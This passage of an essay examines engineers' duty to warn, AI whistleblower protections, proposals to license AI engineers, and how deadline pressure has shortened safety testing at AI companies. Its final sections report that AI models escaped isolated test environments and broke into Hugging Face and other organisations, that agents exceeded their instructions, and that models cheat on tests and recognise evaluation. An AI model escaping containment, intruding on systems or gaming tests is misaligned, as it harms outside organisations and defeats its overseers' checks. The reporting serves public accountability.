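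An engineer can be fired even after following the rules. In another NSPE case, a boiler manufacturer switched to a cheaper supplier of valves and electric switches. A quality control engineer tested the new parts, found them inferior and possibly unsafe, and rejected the first shipment. His supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled him. When the engineer went to senior management, the supervisor fired him for insubordination. The engineer then reported the danger to a federal agency.

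NSPE's board found that he had made a good-faith effort to use the internal channels, that his report was justified, and that firing him was unethical, but it couldn't give him his job back. It treated the dismissal as a sign that he was right to report outside the company. The dismissal showed that the internal channels had closed, but only his tests were evidence about the valves. He had not gone to the company's directors, so on a literal reading he failed De George's third condition, though few people would expect a fired employee to ask them for a hearing.

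Morton Thiokol kept Boisjoly away from the redesign of the seals because he had answered an official inquiry's questions, and he left the company in poor health. He later lectured on engineering ethics. His colleague Allan McDonald also lost his position after testifying, but members of Congress pressured the company, which reinstated him and had him lead the redesign. The difference suggests that powerful outside support can matter as much as being right.

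The best recent figures on retaliation against whistleblowers are lower than Boisjoly believed, as he thought organisations punish everyone who reports outside. Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of the cases, and reporting harmed the whistleblower's career prospects in 43–57% (the ranges reflect missing information). Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats.

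These cases can't show how often an ordinary engineer would suffer retaliation, because famous cases differ from those a company settles quietly. They also can't show how often reporting works, because Beri and Baker included only people whose reports had succeeded. In *Official Channels*, Martin found that formal procedures often don't work as people expect, but he draws on cases of suppressed dissent, which are likely to include many failures, so he doesn't give a success rate either. Beri and Baker's cases do show that success often took persistence. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside, but over 80% had reported outside by their last report.

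Only 13% of the whistleblowers in the sample reported anonymously, but the sample may undercount them because anonymous reports are less likely to become famous cases. Anonymity is also hard to keep when only one person on a team knows about a problem with a weld. In July 2026, US Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they helped a Senate inquiry, according to EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026).

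Protecting the whistleblower's job may not win her colleagues' support. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which colleagues who are implicated stop backing the person who reports, and protecting that person's job does not change their decision. This is a theoretical result rather than a finding about real hospitals. It would fit the footbridge case, where the technician who wrote "passed" would have to admit a mistake to support the engineer.

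### The "Right to Warn" letter

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2m of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

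The signatories asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to support open criticism. They also asked companies to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

Companies and lawmakers have since met some of these requests. Elon Musk's company xAI has promised that staff can report noncompliance anonymously and tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company can rewrite its own promises, but California now requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The request about going public has made the least progress in the United States, where the new state protections mainly cover reports to officials or within the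 company.

### Which AI workers the law protects in late 2026

The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Congress has put protections into more than fifty federal statutes, but those for employees of private companies usually cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. Public employees generally have stronger protection, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but private companies build most frontier AI models.

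Several states and the EU now protect some AI workers, and a federal bill would protect more.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage), or a breach of SB 53 |
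| Illinois's SB 315 | Employees of frontier developers | Dangers or breaches under a law that sets similar thresholds for catastrophe |
| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors in any industry | A breach of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
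| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

New York relies on its general law because legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, before it was final. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the removal a missed opportunity.

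Suppose an AI company cuts short its tests of a model to meet a release date. A product engineer believes the model could help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, and that up to 20 patients could die. SB 53's rule on dangers would not protect her, because managing these risks is not her job and the harm is too small to count as catastrophic. If the company had promised the full tests in its published safety framework, a colleague on the safety team could report the company for breaking that promise. New York's law might protect the product engineer if she could show the danger was substantial and specific. The EU directive could protect her if cutting the tests broke the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

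Even the broader standard may be hard to meet. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that experts disagree about AI risks and often can't say when a danger will arise, so an employee may struggle to prove that it is "substantial and specific". The paper describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help people with incomplete evidence, but it would also protect more reports that turn out to be mistaken.

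The EU directive is more generous in two other ways. It can protect people who go public if the authorities have not acted in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public. It also requires an employer who dismisses someone after a report to prove that the dismissal had another cause. This matters because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and said the firing was unrelated to her objection. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove otherwise.

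The federal bill has not passed. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to open debate on its own. On 6 October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying the armed services committees of both chambers, in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

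In late September Grassley also tried to pass his bill on its own by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure is fast, but a single senator can block it (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). The bill is still pending. It would give workers six years to bring a claim but would not pay them a reward.

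Another proposal could replace some of the state rules. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that a House draft released in June combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop models. The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills, and one sponsor hopes for a November hearing on the frontier safety bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the plan would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it passes, an AI worker in California will need to check which of SB 53's protections survive.

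### Whether resigning discharges the duty

An engineer who resigns no longer has to work on something she thinks is dangerous, and her departure shows how seriously she takes the danger. She may also be freer to speak, although Kokotajlo's case shows that a company can try to silence people who have left. But resigning leaves the rods unchanged, and the project loses the person who understood the weld. Her replacement may never hear about the problem.

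Under De George's theory, an engineer can't fulfill her duty by resigning quietly, because that prevents no harm. Resigning stops her from contributing new work, which matters under Davis's theory, but the city still relies on her earlier calculations and reports. NSPE's rule on substandard plans is consistent with this, since it requires engineers to notify the proper authorities as well as withdraw.

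Staying is worthwhile as long as she has a realistic chance of changing the decision and can do her job without adding to the danger. She risks accepting one bad decision after another to keep her influence over the next. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *The Sound of Silence* describes an unhappy employee's choices as leaving, staying silent or speaking up, and an engineer who stays to speak up can gradually fall silent. She can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as an order to conceal the length of the test.

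A threat to resign works best before the decision takes effect and when several engineers make it together, because a manager can replace one engineer more easily than five. If the engineer does resign, she should tell the council why before the opening day. A letter that mentions only "personal reasons" would leave the council believing that the rods had passed.

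## Who carries the duty, and whether it extends to people who build AI systems

If the footbridge engineer resigns, she leaves behind a technician who wrote "passed", a manager who shortened the test and a council that announced the date. Each helped to open an untested bridge and can blame somebody else. AI developers often work in larger groups, and most don't hold a licence that they could lose for ignoring a danger to the public.

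### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. A later book by Ibo van de Poel and colleagues defines the problem more strictly, as arising when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*).

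Better records will help if the responsible people are only hard to find, but under the stricter definition even perfect records would show nobody at fault. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that other writers conclude too quickly that individual responsibility disappears when people act together. The footbridge case supports them, because a full record would show who stopped the test and who described it as passed.

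The stricter problem arises only when nobody could have seen the danger from their own position. Suppose a company is building software that reads chest scans and tells hospitals which patients to treat first. The data team knows that nearly all its scans came from one make of scanner, but it doesn't know which hospitals will buy the software. Half the buyers use another make, which the sales team knows without realizing that it matters. The test team correctly reports 95% accuracy on the scans it received. If the software then misses sick patients at those hospitals, nobody has ignored a danger they understood.

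Machine learning makes such gaps in responsibility likely. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes companies where separate groups of engineers build parts of a system, the system also depends on other companies' software, and no one person is responsible for every development decision. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, adds data suppliers, operators, investors and regulators to those involved.

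The problem can also arise before anything has gone wrong. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes a backward-looking form, in which nobody can tell who caused a harm, from a forward-looking form, in which people need to act together. The forward-looking form matters more near a deadline, when somebody could still ask which scanners the hospitals use.

### Murata's case for a wider duty

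Murata asks why NASA lost Columbia 17 years after Challenger, even though engineering ethics had by then grown into a discipline that used Challenger as its standard example. He blames the way textbooks tell the story, with an engineer who knows what is right and has to hold out against managers who want something else. He thinks this idea of professional responsibility is too narrow, because engineers usually have to judge under uncertainty and their organisation's habits shape what they see as normal. Even those who suspect a danger may keep quiet. Members of the team that assessed the foam strike on Columbia told investigators they feared ridicule from peers and managers.

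Murata's alternative comes from the philosopher John Ladd, who wrote about the disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Ladd distinguishes responsibility for a job from responsibility for other people's welfare. The first belongs to one person and excuses everyone else ("It's my job, not his"). Many people can hold the second at once, and one person's share does not reduce another's. Ladd calls this second kind "civic virtue" and expects it of every citizen. For Murata, it includes sensitivity to danger and "a healthy fear of failure". He extends it to everyone at NASA and to Congress and the White House, whose political and economic decisions shaped the agency's culture.

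The Columbia accident is good evidence that the duty should not fall only on engineers. NASA adopted the February 2004 deadline to regain politicians' trust, and a code that binds only engineers would not have applied to the people who wanted that deadline.

The natural objection is that when everybody shares a duty, nobody might act on it. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish research funders, raises the same worry about putting clinical research into practice, which may become no one's responsibility if everyone involved is responsible for it. Ladd could answer that a shared duty excuses nobody. But even if everyone can be criticised afterwards, people may still stay silent because they expect a colleague to speak up.

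Suppose five people at the scan company notice that the data came from one make of scanner. Each would have an 80% chance of raising it if alone, but the chance falls to 20% because each assumes that another will. If they decide independently, the chance that anyone speaks up is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, so patients have less protection than if only one person had noticed. If the company makes one of the five responsible for checking the data, and this restores her chance to 80%, the chance that someone speaks up rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 92%.

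The wide and narrow duties therefore work best together. Everyone should notice and mention dangers, and one named person should have to find out whether each is real and decide what to do. *What's my role?* recommends a model of who is responsible for what, which a company could use while still building the system.

After the hotel walkways in Kansas City collapsed, an engineer who had verbally approved an unsafe change, assuming a colleague would catch any mistake, argued that each engineer in the design process was responsible only for his own part of the work. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), by the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, recounts how a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected his argument. The committee held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for every structural part of it.

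### The case for including AI developers

The usual grounds for an engineer's duty are that she knows things the public cannot know, that people rely on her work, and that those at risk have not consented. All three can apply to people who build AI.

Knowledge is the least straightforward. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge stands up, whereas AI developers often can't explain exactly how their model reaches a decision. But they know what data they used, which tests they ran and which they skipped. A patient whose scan goes through the software knows none of this, and her doctor may know only the advertised accuracy.

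People also rely on AI systems they did not choose. A hospital buys the software, and a patient may never learn that it put her at the back of the queue. Sharma makes the same point about police use of facial recognition, which has led to the arrest of misidentified people. These people belong to the public under Luegenbiehl and Davis's definition because they lack the information to protect themselves.

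A bad film recommendation does little harm, but errors can be serious when hospitals use AI to help diagnose and treat patients, as they did for COVID-19. Sharma reports that developers produced hundreds of tools for the pandemic and built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks. One review of 62 models that used chest scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course found none fit for clinical use. Developers had good reason to hurry, since patients were dying, but a tool that doesn't work won't help those patients and may mislead their doctors.

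These reasons support a duty for anyone who builds a system that could seriously hurt people, whatever their job title, but not for everyone who works with AI.

### What weakens the duty and what makes it harder to carry out

AI developers are not licensed. On most accounts they still have the duty, because it rests on the public's ignorance and reliance, which exist with or without a licence. Most engineers in US industry are unlicensed too, and few people would excuse one who ignored a faulty brake. The lack of a licence matters more for Davis's argument, in which each engineer has reason to put safety first because her colleagues do the same. An AI developer who refuses to approve a release can't count on her replacement to refuse as well.

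She also has fewer ways to act, since a company that doesn't need a licensed engineer's signature can proceed without hers. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) adds that engineers who design systems may have little influence in their organisations. They may also see their responsibility as the quality and safety of one product, while managers see theirs as revenue, so nobody takes responsibility for some harms.

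*Just a Cog in the Machine?* suggests a way to deal with this lack of organisation. It discusses nanotechnology researchers, who are also scattered and have no shared way of making decisions. It argues that this doesn't excuse them, and that they may have a "duty to collectivize", meaning to organise so that they can act together. For AI developers who can do little alone, this could mean agreeing on the minimum tests that none of them will skip.

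AI developers also lack a settled standard of safe design. A bridge engineer can compare a rod with a published requirement, but no general rule establishes whether 95% accuracy is good enough for sorting patients. A developer may honestly not know when the risk has become unacceptable, and it would be unfair to blame her as if she did. She can still report what the tests left out. NASA had no test of a real joint at 29°F, and that gap was a reason to delay the launch. Some standards in AI are settled, though, since reviewers of the COVID-19 tools found "basic errors" in how researchers had trained and tested them.

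*What's my role?* warns of a related excuse, that bugs in machine learning are inevitable. Even if they are, a developer is still responsible for looking for the ones she could find.

A developer's duty to raise a risk publicly is weaker when experts disagree about how large the risk is. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a new model will help someone cause a major power cut at 1 in 100 a year, and another puts it at 1 in a million. If the developer can't tell which is right, she has weak grounds for a public accusation, because her evidence would not convince an impartial observer. She should still tell the people who decide that the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, and propose a test that might narrow the gap. The dispute over catastrophes does not weaken her duty to act on ordinary failures, such as the scan software's errors on an unfamiliar scanner.

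The builder's lack of control over how people use a system does most to reduce the duty itself. A steelmaker isn't responsible for every badly designed bridge built with its steel. Likewise, the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every product that other companies will build on it. A company that adapts the model to read chest scans takes on much of the responsibility for testing it on patients.

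But the reduction covers only harms that she could not reasonably foresee or prevent. Ford did not control the drivers who hit the Pinto from behind, but it knew that such crashes would happen. A developer can often predict misuse in the same way. Sharma cites a government report that found only 5% of the 200 FBI agents with access to facial recognition had completed the related training. An engineer who learns this before delivering an upgrade can ask that the agents be trained first. A developer also sometimes chooses to give up control. If her company publishes a model that anyone can download and alter, it can't recall the copies, so it has reason to test more before release.

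The duty extends to AI developers, but it does not cover everything people might do with their work. A developer owes the public an honest account of what she has tested, and she should not approve a system for a use that she has good reason to expect will cause serious harm. Both duties hold whether or not the law recognises her as an engineer.

### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

Sharma proposes to turn this moral duty into a legal one. She thinks the United States should treat AI engineers as it treats doctors, through four connected measures:

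- Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, after accredited training and a test of their competence.
- Professional bodies would write binding technical and ethical standards for different uses of AI, and update them.
- A disciplinary tribunal could fine engineers who broke the standards, or suspend or revoke their licences.
- People harmed by an AI product could sue the engineer for malpractice.

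Sharma would have a federal board run the system and decide what counts as AI engineering, including, for example, whether someone who compiles training data or tests models needs a licence. To address the problem of many hands, she follows the Kansas City ruling and would make whoever gives final approval to an engineering decision responsible for all the work behind it, from selecting the data to red-teaming. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. At the scan company, the approver could no longer avoid responsibility by saying that another team handled the scanners.

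Malpractice liability would let patients sue engineers with whom they had no contract, but it would also give engineers some protection. The court would judge an engineer by the customary standard of care, meaning what competent people in her field do, instead of letting a jury decide what was reasonable. If experts disagreed about the right method, she could follow a minority view that responsible experts supported. Sharma notes that courts do not apply this standard to occupations without licences and enforceable rules, so engineers would have to be licensed first.

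In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) expects these measures to give engineers the power to refuse. AI engineers could push back on a development timeline that compromised documentation and safety checks, just as a hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice. A company that forced an engineer to break the standards would risk liability too, and since it would probably pay for the engineer's insurance, it would have a further reason not to ask.

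This would fix the weak point in Davis's argument, because a manager who replaced the engineer would have to hire another licensed engineer, who would risk the same penalty for approving the release.

How well licensing works would depend on the wording of the standards. A rule to "test on every make of scanner that buyers use" would let an engineer refuse without proving that the software will fail, while a rule to "test adequately" would leave her and her manager arguing about what is adequate. Sharma's evidence comes mainly from the rise of medicine and accounting as professions, and does not show how often a licence leads an engineer to refuse an order. Formal standing is not enough by itself, since many of Boeing's authorized representatives reported undue pressure even though they had the FAA's backing.

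### Objections and Sharma's replies

The legal scholar Bryan Choi supports professional liability for software developers but doubts that it suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, which would push the field to mature. Early standards could forbid the worst practices and become more detailed later, as they did in medicine.

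The reply is convincing for crude minimum rules but less so for detailed ones. Sharma's model of a thorough standard is psychiatry's manual of mental disorders, which she says took thousands of experts six years to produce. ChatGPT appeared less than four years ago, so standards that took six years to write could describe systems that nobody builds any more. While they were being written, the customary standard might protect a careless engineer whose competitors were equally careless.

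In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) had mixed feelings about an early version of the article it discusses and doubted that licensing was feasible. A reader named Stephen argued on the same page that AI differs from medicine and law. He wrote that doctors and lawyers work publicly all over the country and govern themselves state by state, in communities small enough for members to know one another. AI designers, he said, are concentrated in a few places, may have little or no contact with the public, and have incentives to work in secret, and malpractice would do little visible damage to their reputations. He concluded that a national system would rely on the good intentions of people with poor incentives to act ethically.

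The board in Sharma's plan would be federal, so it would not depend on local communities, and it would include members of the public. Colleagues and the public could file complaints, and a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards if engineers were reluctant to discipline their peers.

These measures address the worry about lenient insiders better than the worry about secrecy. A patient can complain about her surgeon because she has met him, but someone harmed by software may never have heard of the data engineer who worked on it. Naming the person who approved the product would help, but only once somebody discovers that the software caused the harm. Colleagues are more likely to know, but in an industry with few employers they may be reluctant to report a company they work for or hope to join. The board would therefore probably need the power to inspect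 records without waiting for a complaint.

Others object that company boards and executives decide what to build, so licensing engineers targets the wrong people. Sharma answers that executives lack the expertise to know whether a plan is feasible or how long it should take, and that hospital managers, too, have to respect clinical limits. But managers at Morton Thiokol and Boeing had engineering advice and overruled it or delayed acting on it. Sharma's answer works only if the law requires the engineer's consent. Otherwise, licensing could leave the engineer to take the blame for a deadline that somebody else chose. Murata's argument also suggests that executives should have duties as well as engineers.

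Critics of licensing also say that professions use it to keep out competitors and raise prices. Sharma accepts some of this. She repeats the complaint that US cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and she says that medical boards lack the money to enforce their standards properly. Her remedies are better funding, antitrust enforcement, and a board split equally between members who practise AI engineering and members who do not. The design is reasonable, but she concedes that medicine, the profession she most wants AI engineers to copy, often fails to police itself.

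Sharma's proposal leaves another gap by exempting research laboratories and open-source communities from licensing, on the grounds that their members are not building products for the public. Yet someone can download an open-source model and use it the same day, and a company could call a system research until shortly before its release. By then the engineers would have made most of the decisions about data and training that Sharma wants the licence to improve. Readers of Schneier's page also pointed out that people can build models in countries with no such rule. A US licence could still govern what companies sell to American hospitals, but not everything that users download.

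### NSPE's position and the end of the software exam

NSPE (2023) adopted the position that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the standards of engineering licensure. Its current statement also covers people who deploy such systems. NSPE wants upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the first launch, which matters for software that changes every few weeks. An engineer who approved scan software in January would have to judge the March version again.

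NSPE also opposed relying on voluntary standards in its comments to the US Office of Management and Budget, and asked for outside verification with a professional engineer in charge. Rick Guerra of NSPE has said that oversight should include the authority to approve or reject an AI project's process or methodology. NSPE's members would gain work from such rules, so legislators should ask whether a licensed civil engineer knows enough to judge a language model. "Direct impact" also needs a definition, because it plainly covers the scan software but may not cover a general-purpose model that a hospital adapts for the same job. NSPE's AI Workgroup is still exploring policy recommendations, according to the notice for *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, an NSPE online event planned for 14 October 2026.

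The United States has already tried a licensing exam for software engineers. NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas engineering board developed it, and it was first offered in 2013, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. In February 2018 NCEES, the national council that runs engineering licensing exams, decided to end it after the April 2019 sitting.

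IEEE-USA blames the low turnout partly on the engineering fundamentals exam that candidates had to pass first, because many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. For software engineers who are prepared for the fundamentals exam, it recommends the computer engineering exam, which includes some software.

The failed exam is weak evidence against Sharma's plan, because software developers could work without a licence and so had little reason to sit it. It does show that a voluntary licence is unlikely to give AI engineers the power to refuse, since an employer can easily hire someone without one. It is also a warning to anyone designing a compulsory exam, because a first paper on subjects that AI engineers never use would keep out competent people without making anyone's scan safer to rely on.

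## What deadline pressure has done to safety work at AI companies

No AI engineer can yet lose a licence for approving a rushed release. As a launch date approaches, each company largely decides for itself how much testing to finish. Outsiders learn about this from company documents, named witnesses and anonymous sources. Company documents are good evidence of embarrassing or expensive problems a company admits, such as a breach or a delay, but weaker evidence of how careful it is. Readers can weigh a named witness's job and motives. Anonymous sources can describe things nobody would say publicly, but readers can't tell how much they saw or how many colleagues disagree with them.

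These sources provide good evidence that testers have had less time as models have become more capable, but much weaker evidence that a deadline caused any particular accident. Companies also stopped some work at their own expense in 2026.

### Less time to test

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, quote his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike spoke under his own name and had run the team concerned, but he described the company's priorities rather than any test it had cut. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with him and had announced his own departure a few days earlier, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that is "both safe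 and beneficial".

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had days to test models, down from months. The newspaper relied on eight unnamed people, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 went through six months of tests, while testers had only days with the newer o3. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

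OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That could well be true for some tests. Suppose staff once checked 20 answers a day and software now checks 2,000. In three days the software would check 6,000 answers, more than the 3,600 that staff could check in six months. Automation helps much less when outside experts need weeks to learn how to get dangerous help from a model.

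The unnamed sources also objected to what OpenAI was testing. To find out whether a model could help a determined user make a biological weapon, testers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on specialist material. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee criticised the practice of testing "checkpoints", versions that the company then trains further. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models. In the footbridge example, this would be like load-testing a rod from an earlier batch. The result may still apply, but someone has to confirm that nothing important has changed.

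OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside tests as a protection against blind spots. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that by July 2026 some outside testers, whom it did not name, had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, attributed the short testing windows to evaluators' dependence on the companies. Because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, he said, "you have to stay on their good side". Boeing's authorized representatives had a similar problem because they checked the aircraft of the company that paid them.

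More time would not solve every problem testers raised. Chan also said models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 of them would cost $1m to $2m, excluding the cost of running it.

### The Hugging Face incident

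On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were being tested on cybersecurity and had searched for the answers. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a research system OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

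OpenAI's monitoring had clearly failed, but it is less clear that schedule pressure caused the failure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, sets out plans to secure the company's research environments, monitor more of the reasoning that models write down, and do more alignment research. These plans suggest that OpenAI saw weaknesses in containment and monitoring, but they don't show that anyone skipped a safeguard to save time. A release deadline is an especially poor explanation in the case of the research system, which had no release date, although pressure to develop models quickly could also have affected research.

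Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar accidents during cybersecurity tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Even accurate company documents can arrive months late. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. If each break-in happened in a single run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000, and a tester with time for 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. A short test can miss behaviour that rare even if the people running it do everything right.

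### Pauses and a release held back

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training in the summer. It paused again in September. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) describes the second pause and the decision to hold back a new model. Anthropic's delay came later, and the most detailed account of it is UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

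| When in 2026 | What the company stopped | The reason it gave | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI: frontier training | The Hugging Face incident, and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyber abilities | Company document, named chief executive |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and some had accessed government websites | Company statement |
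| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | Statement by a named official |
| 30 November | Anthropic: early training of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, not an incident | Essay by the chief executive |

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of staff concerns stopping a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Before the Challenger launch, managers expected engineers to prove that the seals would fail. By OpenAI's account, the model had to meet the company's standard before release, so researchers did not have to prove that it would cause harm.

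Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its setbacks had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause came 11 days after the company listed on the stock market and raised about $81bn. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving models to security, monitoring and similar work, and is moving over 100 more employees. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei expects them to recover part of the lost time.

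A company may have several reasons to pause. OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 delay a day before AI executives met President Trump, while the industry was under pressure to show restraint. Outsiders can't separate such motives from concern about safety, but giving up income is better evidence of caution than only promising it.

As stated, the conditions for restarting are too vague for an outsider to check. OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Neither condition includes a specific result like the two million cycles that the footbridge council could check for. If a rival releases a strong model in the meantime, the people judging whether they have done enough will also be under pressure to restart.

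### What employees have said

Some resignations tell us little about the effect of deadlines. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. He could have been referring to schedule pressure, but also to many other disagreements.

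David Robinson is a stronger witness because he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its rules on dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In October he resigned and published an essay in the Atlantic. CNA quotes his charge that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks necessary. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he considered staying to fight for change, but found this almost impossible because everything moved so fast.

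Robinson mainly criticizes "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases a system, finds problems and improves its safeguards. He argues that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

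Iterative deployment has a reasonable defence, because real users find problems that testers would not think to look for. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also learned much of what they know from accidents. The method works as long as a company can survive and repair its mistakes, so the dispute is about whether the next failure will be repairable. Robinson thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI is possible. If he is right, a company has to show that its safeguards work before release instead of relying on users' experience.

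OpenAI replied that it makes sure models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had done both within the previous two months. But OpenAI didn't address Robinson's complaint about expertise, and he could see the new safeguards and monitoring it cited as more of the same method. Some readers online asked how much OpenAI stock he had sold before he objected. His wealth may explain why he could afford to resign, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong about the launches he oversaw.

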